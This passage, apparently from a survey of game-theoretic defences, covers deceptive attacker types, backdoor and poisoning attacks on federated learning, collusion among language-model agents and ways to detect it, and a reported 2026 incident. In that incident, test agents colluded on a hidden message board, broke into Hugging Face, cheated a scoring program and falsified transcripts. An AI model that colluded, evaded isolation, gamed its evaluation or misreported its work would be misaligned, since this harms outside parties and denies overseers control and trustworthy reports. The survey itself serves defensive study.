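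3. The defender plays the strategy listed for the imitated type, and the attacker takes the action listed with it.

The solver searches for the menu that gives the defender the highest average payoff once every type has chosen its best disguise. In the poacher example, the strategies on the best menu are the same as before, but type B now has to attack area 2. Type B is indifferent between the areas, so the defender can make area 2 strictly better for it by patrolling area 1 very slightly more often. This lowers the defender's payoff against type B by 0.005.

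Type A no longer gains by posing as type B, because it would have to attack area 2, where its expected payoff is −1/3, compared with 0 for behaving honestly. (The paper prints −1, but the payoff table gives −1/3.) The defender's average payoff rises to 0.2475, almost what it would have earned against honest poachers. With the best single commitment for both types, the defender would have earned 0.

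Ignoring deception can reduce the defender's payoff much more than in this example. In another game from the paper, a defender who tries to learn the attacker's type and believes its disguise gets a payoff arbitrarily close to zero, while one who skips learning and plays a single fixed strategy against both types would earn 0.5. Deception can also help the defender. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to value cooperation persuades the leader to commit to it, and both do better than they would by defecting.

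#### How hard the best menu is to find

If attackers were honest about their types, a solver could find the best commitment for each type separately in polynomial time. Deception rules this out, because changing the commitment for one type can alter which disguise every other type prefers. When payoffs run from 0 to 1, a simple method guarantees at least 1/*t* of the best payoff with *t* types. Gan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially larger share unless P = NP, even if the attacker has only three actions. The problem becomes tractable if the number of types is small and fixed.

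Another way to make the problem tractable is to use a menu on which no attacker type gains from a disguise, and to let each entry be a lottery over several strategies and responses. A linear program then finds the best menu in polynomial time. Such a menu always exists, and the best one gives the defender at least as high a payoff as the best single commitment. In one example with three types, the lotteries raise the defender's payoff from at most 1/3 to 2/3.

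In simulations on randomly generated games, deception hurt the defender less than in the worst cases. Even a defender who naively believed the attacker usually earned close to what it would have earned against an honest one. The loss grew with the number of attacker types, and was clearer when some types opposed the defender more strongly than others. Random games probably understate the danger in security, because they include many attackers whose interests partly match the defender's.

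The countermeasure also assumes that the attacker keeps up its disguise after the defender finishes learning. If type A can pose as type B and then attack area 1, it again gets almost 1 and the menu does not deter it. The defender's average payoff falls to about −0.0025, slightly below the 0 it could get from a single commitment for both types. Gan and colleagues leave such attackers to future work, but expect that a suitably designed menu could still match the best single commitment.

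### Learning a commitment against several types

Sometimes the defender knows the possible attacker types and the probability of meeting each one in each state of the system, but not what each action is worth or how it changes the state. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) introduced a version of Q-learning for Markov games of this kind, called Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning.

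For every attacker type, the algorithm keeps one table of the defender's estimated long-run payoffs and one of the attacker's. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The simulator draws an attacker type at random, using the probabilities for the current state.
2. The defender draws an action from its current mixed strategy, and the simulated attacker plays its current best response. Each sometimes explores at random.
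3. The simulator returns both sides' rewards and the next state.
4. The algorithm updates the entry for this pair of actions in both tables for the type it drew. The target for each is the reward plus γ times that player's value in the next state.
5. A solver treats the tables for all types at the current state as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. It returns the defender's new commitment, each type's best response and the new values.

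The last step uses the kind of mixed-integer program described in the previous section. The program has to include every attacker type, because a change in the defender's strategy that helps against one type can make another switch its attack.

Suppose the next state is the previous section's U/D game with two attacker types, and the second type has probability 0.1. The defender's best commitment is the even mix, which gives it 3.5 − 0.2 = 3.3. With a reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.8, the target for the defender's table is 0.5 + 0.8 × 3.3 = 3.14.

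The update resembles Nash Q-learning but uses a Stackelberg solution instead of a Nash equilibrium, which avoids having to choose among equilibria. The simulator supplies the attacker's rewards, so the quality of the results depends on how well those rewards reflect what attackers want.

#### Does it converge?

Sengupta and Kambhampati claim that the algorithm converges to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and their appendix adds that this holds under specific conditions. Their proof requires the update to be a contraction, but it isn't one here, just as Bowling's counterexample showed for Nash Q-learning with mixed kinds of stage game. In the U/D game with two types, the best probability of U jumps from 0.5 to 0.2 when the second type's probability passes 0.15. At that point, a tiny error in the defender's estimated payoffs can cause the same jump, which changes the first type's value from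 0.5 to 0.8. The error in the proof is that it treats the attacker's value as a maximum over the defender's strategies, although the defender chooses its strategy to maximize its own payoff.

The algorithm also solves each state separately, so it can miss the best commitment for the whole game, because a commitment about a later state can change what the attacker does earlier.

Learning may still work in a particular application despite both flaws. They matter less if the defender alone determines the next state, because each attacker's best response then depends only on its immediate payoffs. The first of the paper's two experiments has this structure.

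#### Moving a web application between configurations

Both experiments concern moving target defence, in which the defender keeps changing a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. In the first, a web application can run in four configurations, each combining Python or PHP with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. At each step, the defender chooses the next configuration and incurs a penalty for switching, which is larger when the two configurations differ more.

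The three attacker types are a database hacker with 269 possible attacks, a mainstream hacker with 48, and a novice, who uses ready-made tools, with 34. Sengupta and Kambhampati took the attacks from a public database of software vulnerabilities and based the payoffs on standard severity scores. The attackers always knew the defender's strategy and chose the best response to it.

The algorithm had three main competitors:

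- Uniform random switching chooses each configuration with equal probability.
- The best earlier static strategy uses payoffs given in advance and ignores which configuration is currently running.
- A Bayesian version of EXP-Q learning adapts to the rewards it receives, but does not anticipate that the attacker will change its response.

Over six trials, the new algorithm got higher rewards than random switching in all four states. In two of them it also beat the static strategy and EXP-Q, with rewards close to 0, the maximum possible. In the other two it did about as well as EXP-Q, and the static strategy never visited them. EXP-Q sometimes cycled, moving towards an action that had brought high rewards and then away again when the attacker changed its attack to exploit this.

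| Method | Average time for one trial |
|---|---|
| Static strategy | 84 seconds |
| Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning | 151 seconds |
| Bayesian EXP-Q | 225 seconds |
| Bayesian Nash Q-learning | More than an hour |

The second experiment places intrusion detectors in a small cloud network with three non-terminal states and only one attacker type, so ordinary Nash Q-learning could be compared with the Stackelberg method. Over ten trials of 100 episodes, it did slightly worse than the Stackelberg method in one state and about equally well in the others. The large difference in the first experiment was therefore in computing time. Bayesian Nash Q-learning did not finish in that experiment, so how well it would have defended the application could not be measured.

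In both experiments, the attackers came from the same list and with the same probabilities that the defender used in training. Wrong probabilities can lower the defender's payoff. In the U/D game, a defender that thinks the second type appears 5 per cent of the time plays the even mix. If that type really appears half the time, the defender averages 2.5 when it could have averaged 3.2. Sengupta and Kambhampati suggest that a defender that can interact with real attackers should update the probabilities as it goes, but an attacker that imitates another type can mislead the defender.

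### Adapting the defence during an attack

The 2020 method produces one fixed strategy for all attacker types. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, use the same kind of game but let the defence adapt to the attacker it meets. They apply it to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the model to some of the devices and combines the changes they propose.

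In untargeted poisoning, malicious devices send changes to try to make the model less accurate in general. In a backdoor attack, they send changes that train it to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an input contains a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. An attacker type specifies each malicious device's goal, method and settings, so a single type can describe a mixture of attacks.

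The server is the defender. In each round it sets three numbers that control how it filters and combines the changes and how it cleans the finished model. A neural network with weights θ chooses these numbers. An ordinary Bayesian Stackelberg defence would choose θ to perform best on average when each type best-responds. The meta-Stackelberg defence instead chooses weights that perform well after a short period of learning:

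maximise the average over types *i* of J(θ + η · *g_i*, φ_i)

Here *g_i* is the direction of the weight change calculated from play against type *i*, η is the size of that change, φ_i is that type's best response to the adapted defence, and J is the defender's total reward.

In the U/D game with two attacker types, a defender who uses a fixed strategy has to compromise between them. A defender who could recognise the type would get 3.5 against the first and 3.2 against the second. If the second type has a probability of 0.15, that averages 3.455, compared with 3.2 for the best fixed commitment.

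#### Training before and during deployment

The server first trains in a simulator. It holds a small sample of real data, 100 images for one task and 200 for the other, and uses a generative model to produce more. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw several attacker types from the list.
2. For each type, let the current defence take one learning step against that type's current attack.
3. Hold this adapted defence fixed and train the attacker against it by reinforcement learning, until it is close to a best response.
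4. Test the adapted defence against the improved attacker and calculate how its weights should change.
5. Average these changes over the types and apply them to the shared starting weights.

In deployment, the server starts from these weights and keeps learning from the changes that devices send. It adapts for 50 rounds on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Full training lasts 500 and 1,000 rounds respectively. The server cannot see the devices' data, so it estimates its rewards from generated data and simulated triggers. Li and colleagues report that the defence failed without either the initial training or the later adaptation.

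Training provably reaches an approximate first-order equilibrium, where neither side can gain much by changing its weights slightly, though a large change might still help either side. For an error of ε, the number of iterations grows as 1/ε² and the number of samples per iteration as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many samples in total.

The proof assumes that whatever helps the attacker hurts the defender. This fits untargeted poisoning but not every backdoor. In one test without a special defence, a backdoor worked on every triggered input but left the model's ordinary accuracy at 71 per cent, the same as without an attack. Another assumption, about the shape of the reward function, has experimental support but no theoretical justification, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

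#### Results against known attacks

The main comparison uses a simpler variant, meta-RL, which trains against fixed attacks that don't respond to the defence. The server trained on two kinds of poisoning, two kinds of backdoor and the case of no attack, then faced the same attacks alone or in combination. The figures are averages over 500 rounds on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent. FLTrust with NeuroClip is a combination of two existing defences that the researchers tuned by hand.

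| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust with NeuroClip | Meta-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 / 10 | 71 / 11 | 71 / 10 |
| Local model poisoning | 11 / 12 | 71 / 10 | 71 / 4 |
| Distributed backdoor | 70 / 78 | 66 / 99 | 67 / 28 |
| Both together | 11 / 18 | 60 / 84 | 69 / 21 |

The learned defence does little better than the tuned combination against poisoning alone. Its advantage is much larger against the distributed backdoor, in which several devices each plant part of the trigger, and against the mixture. The backdoor still works on more than a fifth of triggered inputs. These results show that the server can recognise and handle attacks it has practised against. They do not test the Stackelberg part of the method, because the attackers in this comparison did not adapt.

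#### An attacker who waits

A defence that adapts to the attacker's observed behaviour gives the attacker a reason to disguise itself. In the two-type U/D game, an attacker of the second type could respond with R, as the first type would, until the defender moved to the even mix. The attacker could then switch to L and get 2, leaving the defender with 1.5.

The training procedure does not prepare the server well for an attacker that delays its attack. The simulated attacker improves its attack against a defence that has already adapted, so it never learns to behave harmlessly while the defence is adapting. Its actions also depend only on the current model, so it has no direct way to wait for a particular round. A real attacker could send mild changes for the first 100 rounds and then begin the serious attack.

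### Attackers outside the list

Every method that uses attacker types must allow for a real attacker that matches none of them. Suppose an unlisted attacker in the U/D game always plays L, perhaps because it values something the defender has not thought of. The table compares three strategies.

| Probability of U | First listed type | Second listed type | Unlisted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
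| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The commitment that does best against the two listed types does worst against the unlisted one. Always playing U is the only commitment that guarantees 2 against every attacker, but it earns 1.2 less against the attackers the defender expected. A robust commitment protects against attackers whose preferences differ slightly from those listed, but not against one with a different aim. Bayesian Strong Stackelberg Q-learning has no mechanism for handling an unlisted type, because its tables and solver cover only the types in the simulator. A menu of commitments doesn't solve the problem either, since an unlisted attacker can choose whichever entry suits it best.

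The meta-Stackelberg defence has the strongest claim to cover new attacks. Li and colleagues prove a bound on how far the defender's result against an unseen attack can differ from its average result against the attacks in training. The bound depends on how differently the attacks behave over the whole training run. If an unseen attack does something in 1 per cent of rounds that the familiar attacks never do, it will almost certainly do so at least once in 500 rounds. The measure of difference is then about 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. The bound also applies only to attackers with fixed strategies.

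In experiments, a server that had trained only against adaptive attackers adapted quickly to local model poisoning, which it had not seen before, and did only slightly worse than a server that had trained against that attack. But the meta-RL server, which had trained only against fixed attacks, adapted slowly to an adaptive attacker on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. Training against strong attackers therefore seems to prepare a defence for weaker ones with the same goal.

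Unfamiliar backdoors were harder to defend against. When the server knew which wrong answer the attacker wanted but not the trigger, it trained against the most damaging triggers a generative model could produce, but the real backdoor still worked on nearly half of triggered inputs at the end of training. When the server knew the trigger but not the wrong answer, its results were unstable because it sometimes defended against a different answer from the one the attacker wanted. Results improved in both cases when the server also tried to reconstruct the trigger and some of the devices' data during deployment, but this requires the server to know that it is looking for a backdoor.

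Li and Zhu, two researchers from the 2024 project, take a broader approach in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025). They argue that defenders should expect some attacks to succeed and should design systems that keep essential functions running, recover and learn. Game theory helps designers decide how much a defending AI agent may do on its own, what information it receives and when it acts. A defence that limits the damage from any break-in depends less on whether the defender's list of possible attackers includes the real one.

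The defender still has to decide how much to learn about an intruder. Li and Zhu describe a defending agent that suspects an intruder has taken over a machine. The agent can isolate the machine immediately, which limits the damage but may reveal its suspicion, or let the intruder continue in a controlled environment and try to infer its goals. An intruder who suspects it is being watched in this way has the same reason as the poacher to act like a different type.

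## Attackers that act as a team

The methods so far mostly model one attacker at a time. Attackers who plan together can succeed where each would fail alone, and a Nash equilibrium does not rule this out.

Suppose five agents decide by majority vote whether a program is safe to install. The program is unsafe, but each agent gains 1 if the majority votes to install it. If all five vote honestly, no agent can gain by changing only its own vote, because the result would still be four to one against. Honest voting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although every agent would prefer the wrong result. If three agents change their votes together, the result flips and each of them gains 1.

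*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) defines a player's regret as the most it could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. When all agents vote honestly, each agent's regret is zero, so an audit that checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

### What a shared coin adds

In another game, two attackers each choose one of two doors, and a defender guards one. The attackers succeed only if they choose the same door and it is unguarded. If both always choose door 1 and the defender always guards it, the attackers always fail. Neither attacker can do better by switching alone, because they would then choose different doors. This is another Nash equilibrium that a pair can break, since the attackers would succeed every time if both switched to door 2.

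The attackers have to randomise to guarantee some chance of success against a defender who knows their strategy. Suppose they choose independently, picking door 1 with probabilities *x* and *y*. They meet at door 1 with probability *xy* and at door 2 with probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). The defender guards the door where they are more likely to meet, so the attackers' chance of success is the smaller of these two numbers. It is largest when *x* and *y* are both 1/2, which gives 1/4. The attackers then choose different doors half of the time and fail whatever the defender does.

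If both attackers follow the same coin toss, they always choose the same door. The defender guards that door at most half the time, so the attackers succeed with probability 1/2.

Game theorists have a name for each case. In a team-maxmin equilibrium, the members of a team randomise separately and choose the strategies that guarantee the team the highest expected payoff. In the correlated form, usually shortened to TMECor, the members can draw a joint plan together before play but cannot communicate once play begins. McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*, express the correlated form as a single problem:

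max over μ_T of [min over μ_O of *u*(μ_T, μ_O)]

Here *u* is the team's expected payoff, and μ_T is a probability distribution over joint plans, which specify what every team member does. μ_O is the corresponding distribution for the opposing side, which may also be a team. In the door game, the best μ_T gives probability one half to "both choose door 1" and one half to "both choose door 2". Team members can always ignore the shared coin and randomise separately, so the correlated form guarantees the team at least as much as separate randomising does.

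A defender should plan for the correlated form even if the attackers have no shared coin. Whatever probabilities the defender uses, it guards one of the doors at most half the time. Attackers who learn those probabilities can agree in advance to go to that door, and will succeed at least half the time without a coin. The defender therefore cannot hold their success rate below 1/2, even though attackers with separate coins can guarantee only 1/4.

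With one attacker and one defender in a zero-sum game, von Neumann's theorem makes these two guarantees equal. The theorem requires that a player who can use either of two strategies can also use any mixture of them. Two attackers flipping separate coins cannot produce an even mixture of "both choose door 1" and "both choose door 2", but they can if they share a coin, and both guarantees are then 1/2. For the same reason, McAleer and colleagues call the correlated problem convex, which usually makes optimisation easier, and the uncorrelated problem non-convex.

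The correlated form still understates what attackers can do if they can send messages during the attack. Suppose one attacker can see which door the defender is guarding today. Without messages, the pair succeeds with probability at most 1/2 against a defender who guards each door equally often, because the other attacker has to choose a door without knowing which one is guarded. With a single message, the pair is certain to succeed.

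### Why team equilibria are hard to compute

*Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) explains that if the team is treated as one player, finding the correlated equilibrium is the same as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. However, team members usually have different information. A joint plan must base each member's actions only on what that member can see, and members may have to share information through visible actions, as bridge partners do with bids.

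The number of joint plans grows exponentially with team size, as the number of joint actions does in Nash Q-learning. Two attackers who can each face ten situations, with two actions in each, have about a million joint plans. Even if the opponent's strategy is fixed, finding the team's best response is NP-hard. McAleer and colleagues report that the best exact methods run out of time or memory on games with more than a few tens of thousands of possible endings.

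The Team-PSRO algorithm finds approximate best responses by reinforcement learning. It extends policy space response oracles (PSRO), a neural-network version of the double oracle method. That method solves a small version of a game, adds each side's best response, and repeats. In Team-PSRO, each addition is a set of policies trained together, one for each member of a team. Training them together matters in the door game because, if the defender guards door 1 and both attackers choose it, an algorithm that improves one attacker at a time cannot raise the team's payoff by moving either one.

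The team's members learn from a shared reward, with the help of a critic that takes all their observations as input. As in the Nash Q-Network, the critic is used only in training.

The paper also proposes mix-and-match, which enlarges the list of strategies without extra training by combining one member's policy from one best response with a partner's policy from another. After ten rounds, each two-member team has 100 joint strategies to choose from instead of ten.

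If every best response is exact, the method eventually reaches a TMECor, although it may have to add every possible joint plan first. If the best responses are trained, the quality of the result depends on how well they are trained. The algorithm also estimates exploitability as the amount the newest best responses win against the current strategies. This estimate is a lower bound, like other estimates that rely on trained attackers.

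#### Results in games

McAleer and colleagues tested exact versions of the method on two small team games, a four-player form of Kuhn poker and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. Both versions needed fewer best responses than fictitious team play, an older method. Mix-and-match needed the fewest, but took longer overall because best responses are quick to compute in games this small. McAleer and colleagues claim that the method converges in these experiments, but they also list as a limitation that progress in Kuhn poker levelled off indefinitely even with exact best responses.

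The large test was a simulated football game in which each player could see only some of the opponents. On all three performance measures, Team-PSRO beat ordinary self-play, in which one team keeps training against the other. Mix-and-match did better still. These results show only that the teams played well against particular opponents.

Later results suggest that other opponents could easily beat such teams. The project page for *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* gives win rates for Team-PSRO and H-PSRO against teams trained with three cooperative learning methods. H-PSRO is a version of Team-PSRO for teams whose members have different abilities.

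| Opponent's training method | Team-PSRO wins | H-PSRO wins |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 95% | 100% |
| MAT | 20% | 59% |
| HAPPO | 10% | 85% |

Team-PSRO trains its best responses with MAPPO. It did well against teams trained the same way but lost most of its matches against the other two, which fits the warning that a weak best response hides weaknesses in the defence.

*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) presents an algorithm that reduces computation by approximating a restricted form of the correlated equilibrium. The algorithm updates teammates one after another, and a setting controls how much of their possible coordination it samples. Sampling less makes training faster but can lower the payoff the team can guarantee.

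### When some of the defender's own agents may be corrupted

A defender who runs many agents may not know which of them an attacker has taken over, whereas in a team game everyone knows who is on which side. *Defending Against Unknown Corrupted Agents* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2024) studies a Markov game with *n* agents in which the attacker can corrupt any group of up to *k* of them after training and make them do anything.

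Nika and colleagues' solution is the Adversarially Robust Nash Equilibrium. Roughly, each agent's strategy must be a good response to the others' strategies when up to *k* agents may be working for the attacker. They prove that such an equilibrium exists in general-sum Markov games. They also give an algorithm that computes the equilibrium from a model of the game, and prove that the algorithm converges under standard assumptions.

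For larger problems, Nika and colleagues propose Adversarially Robust Training, in which each agent learns independently. The agents adjust their strategies in small steps to raise their payoffs, while a simulated attacker adjusts the corrupted agents' behaviour to lower those payoffs. They report that this made agents more resilient in cooperative games and in games that mix cooperation with competition.

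The equilibrium still protects against honest agents deviating alone, but not as a coalition. It covers only coalitions controlled by an attacker and limited to *k* agents, so the designer has to choose *k*. The number of possible groups grows quickly with *k* and the number of agents. There are 15 groups of up to two among five agents, and 21,699 groups of up to five among 20 agents.

A larger *k* can also make the system reject more legitimate requests, even when no agent is corrupted. Suppose five agents review requests, and a request goes through if enough of them approve. Honest agents always reject harmful requests, but each approves a legitimate one only 90 per cent of the time. If *k* agents are corrupted, they approve every harmful request, so the system must require at least *k* + 1 approvals.

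| Corrupted agents tolerated (*k*) | Approvals required | Legitimate requests approved if all agents are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 99.95% |
| 2 | 3 | 99.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 91.9% |
| 4 | 5 | 59.0% |

If the designer chooses *k* = 2 and the attacker corrupts three agents, every harmful request goes through. Past failures of single agents may be a poor basis for choosing *k*, because five copies of the same language model share the same weaknesses. A message that corrupts one may well corrupt all five.

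### Measuring collusion between language-model agents

Team-PSRO and Adversarially Robust Training both search for strategies that hold up against the worst a group could do. Recent work on language-model agents mostly tries to detect collusion from what agents write and do. Detection doesn't require the defender to know the attackers' payoffs, but it provides no guarantee against colluders who change their behaviour to evade it.

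*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how much groups of agents collude. The agents work on shared tasks: assigning software tickets, moving patients and supplies between hospital departments, or scheduling meetings. In the ticket task, agents acting for engineers discuss the tickets, then each claims one or skips. The group's score rises with the number and priority of tickets claimed, and falls with the cost of the work and with duplicate claims.

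The tests use two main measures. The first, coalition advantage, is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it. If each outsider could have gained 4 by changing only its own action, and each colluder could have gained 1, the advantage is 3. For the second measure, a language model reads the conversation and scores it for collusion from 0 to 5.

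Nakamura and colleagues ran 19 models under three conditions. In the control, all agents shared one public channel. In the second, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel, with no suggestion that they should collude. In the third, they had the private channel and an instruction to maximise their joint reward. Changes in the table are relative to the control.

| Result | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
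|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| Collusion score rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

According to the paper's abstract, most models tend to collude when they have a private channel. The evidence for collusive actions is weak, however, because a fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 19 tosses about a third of the time. In the appendix's tests of the averages, the private channel raised the collusion score by 0.51 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

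A longer test of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, did find a significant rise in coalition advantage. Nakamura and colleagues chose this model because it had shown a large effect in the first test, and they treat the result as exploratory. They also cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel, since two agents who can talk more may just get better at avoiding duplicate claims, which helps the whole group.

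When the instructions did call for harm, the damage depended on the colluders' roles. In the hospital task, one agent controls the stock of shared supplies. The benign groups and most coalitions that included this agent had an overall regret of 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions that included it and tried to damage the whole system, even if they harmed themselves too, raised this to between 0.16 and 0.3. Coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer ways to do damage. Some agents made plans to collude but failed to carry them out, even when they were allowed to act first.

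Persuasion didn't reliably help colluders either. Of the three tactics tested, presenting bad choices as helpful and claiming authority each lowered the colluders' average regret in five of nine combinations of model and communication network, while offering favours did so in three. Colluders sometimes talked themselves into claiming the same ticket.

These tests measure what current models do under given instructions. They do not train a coalition to find its best response, so a low score doesn't show that a system would withstand a coalition that had been trained this way.

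Nakamura and colleagues also tested two countermeasures. In the first, a language model read the private channel and used the public one to report any coordination over tickets. Over 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, this cut average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. In the second, every agent could see a reliable record of when a colleague was free. The share of agents who believed false claims about that colleague fell from 8 in 40 to none. The first countermeasure works only if the defender knows about the private channel and can read it.

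### Finding the colluders

*GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify and isolate the colluders. In its main experiments, five agents, two of them malicious, discuss a question about general knowledge, mathematics or programming for up to three rounds. The attackers can see only the public conversation, so they can coordinate only through instructions they received beforehand, much like a joint plan in TMECor.

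The two attackers use one of three coordinated strategies. In false consensus, they endorse each other's wrong answers so that the other agents conform. In targeted suppression, they both keep attacking the credibility of one honest agent. In group exclusion, they reject everything the other agents contribute. The baseline is two attackers acting alone, using whichever of two individual strategies works better for each model. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the group chose a wrong answer.

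| Model | Acting alone | False consensus | Targeted suppression | Group exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31.6 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.4 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 54.4 |

The best coordinated strategy beat the best individual one by 7 to 19 percentage points. Two attackers in a group of five cannot outvote the three honest agents, so the group would seem safe if we counted only votes. To win a majority vote, the attackers would have to change at least one honest agent's mind.

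The defence has three stages:

1. An auditor labels each message as support, questioning or information, and builds a graph of who supports and who attacks whom. It flags groups whose members support each other and attack outsiders.
2. Flagged agents receive multiple-choice questions designed to make malicious agents give themselves away. A search procedure selects the questions that best separate malicious from honest agents in simulations where the defender knows which is which.
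3. The system blocks all further messages from agents that fail this test.

Average detection accuracy ranged from 71 to 88 per cent, depending on the model and the attack. If accuracy counts individual agents, a detector that called every agent honest would score 60 per cent, because three of the five are honest. Against false consensus, accuracy was 63.4 per cent with the graph alone and 83.2 per cent with the questions added, so most of the useful information came from the questions.

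GroupGuard beat G-Safeguard, the strongest of the earlier detectors, by only about one percentage point on average and did slightly worse in one of nine comparisons, though Tao and colleagues claim a significant improvement. GroupGuard's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need labelled attacks for training. In one experiment, blocking the detected agents brought the group's accuracy back to 94.2 per cent, close to its level without an attack.

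The attackers in these tests followed fixed strategies and did not adapt to the detector. Colluders who knew how the graph worked could support each other less often or sometimes support outsiders. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may imitate honest agents in this way and leave the problem to future work.

### Making collusion unprofitable

A designer can also change the payoffs so that colluders have a reason to betray each other. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for robots, vehicles and other agents that act in the physical world. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins the system. The first agent to submit a valid report of planned collusion, with evidence, receives the other colluders' deposits. An agent that makes a false report loses a separate deposit. As in a Nash equilibrium, the coalition is stable only if no single member gains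 by leaving it.

Suppose ten agents share 100 tasks, and each task pays 3 and costs 2 to carry out. An honest agent does ten tasks and earns a profit of 10. If two agents collude to take all the tasks, each does 50 and earns 50. A colluder who reports the other receives one deposit, so the deposit must be at least 50, five times an honest agent's profit, to make reporting as profitable as colluding.

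The colluders may also skip some of their tasks and still collect payment. If each skips 20, its profit rises to 90 and the deposit has to rise with it. If each skips all 50, the deposit has to be 150. Liu and colleagues give a general bound of half the number of tasks multiplied by an amount per task. If that amount is the profit, the bound is 50, which doesn't cover skipped work. If it is the full payment, the bound is 150, which covers every case.

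Larger coalitions are easier to break. If five colluders divide all the tasks and do the work, each earns 20. A member who reports the others receives four deposits, so a deposit of 5 is enough.

Colluders can respond by requiring deposits of their own, which a member forfeits by reporting the others. Liu and colleagues counter this by keeping reports anonymous with ring signatures, which prove that a message came from someone in a group without revealing who. The other colluders then can't tell whose deposit to seize.

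This protection fails in a coalition of two, because the member who did not report knows that the other one did. Two is also the coalition size that requires the largest deposit from honest agents. The colluders could also agree that they all lose their deposits if anyone reports. A reporter would then lose money even without being identified, and large enough deposits would make reporting unprofitable again.

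The scheme also depends on conditions outside the game. The system manager must be honest and able to check the evidence by watching whether the accused agents behave as the report predicted. The manager therefore still has to detect collusion, but it knows which agents and which plan to look for. The agents must also care about money and reason well enough to respond to the reward. Liu and colleagues report that in simulations and physical experiments the scheme led colluders to defect and kept performance close to that of a system without collusion. The transactions for each use cost about 30 cents.

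### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

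Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says about 1,200 agents used the board, each in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it separate from the others. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR counted more than 70,000 messages on the board and found that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The comparison below covers what a game model written before the test would have needed to include to predict this.

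**Players.** The agents were supposed to work separately, so the natural model would have had one agent facing one defender. But the coalition formed during the test and included about 58 per cent of the 1,200 agents, so a robust equilibrium would have needed a *k* of about 700. Few designers would have chosen a number that large for agents they believed to be isolated. To use Team-PSRO, they would have had to specify in advance which agents belonged to the team. The model would also have had to include Hugging Face as a player, although it was not part of the test and had no say in how OpenAI ran it.

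**Payoffs.** METR found that these agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked, whereas a typical security model assumes that attackers want to steal data or cause damage. Greenblatt reports that they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept such cheats. A cheat that works for one agent can work for all of them, and an agent loses nothing by sharing it if each is scored separately. This would give the agents a reason to act as a team even if nobody told them to. Their gain also didn't equal Hugging Face's loss, so a zero-sum model would have misjudged which targets attracted them.

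The deposits that Liu and colleagues propose would have done little to deter agents whose goal was a test score. A penalty would have had to lower that score, and the agents were already trying to deceive the program that set it.

A model that assumed the sandboxes isolated the agents would have let them randomise only separately, as in the team-maxmin equilibrium. The correlated form of that equilibrium would also have underestimated them, because it allows a joint plan before play but no messages afterwards, and the agents' message board carried an average of nearly 60 messages per agent. In the door game, being able to send messages during play raises the attackers' chance of success from 1/2 to certainty once any of them has seen the guard.

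A detector such as GroupGuard would have faced similar problems. It builds its graph from messages, so it would have needed access to a board that was not supposed to exist. The agents' own records were not fully reliable either. According to noze's summary, 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined were falsified.

The version of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. One refusal does little to stop a coalition of 700, but alerting the people running the test might have stopped it. A model that treats all the agents as one attacker leaves out the possibility that one of them will refuse or alert someone.

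That simpler model would still have been useful before the test. It assumes that the agents share everything they know, so the designer doesn't need to know the right *k* or list every channel. It would also have shown how much the defence relied on isolation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If the controls may fail, a designer has to calculate the loss with the channels both open and closed, and still has to know the agents' goals to predict where they will go.

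## Solving larger games by adding strategies step by step

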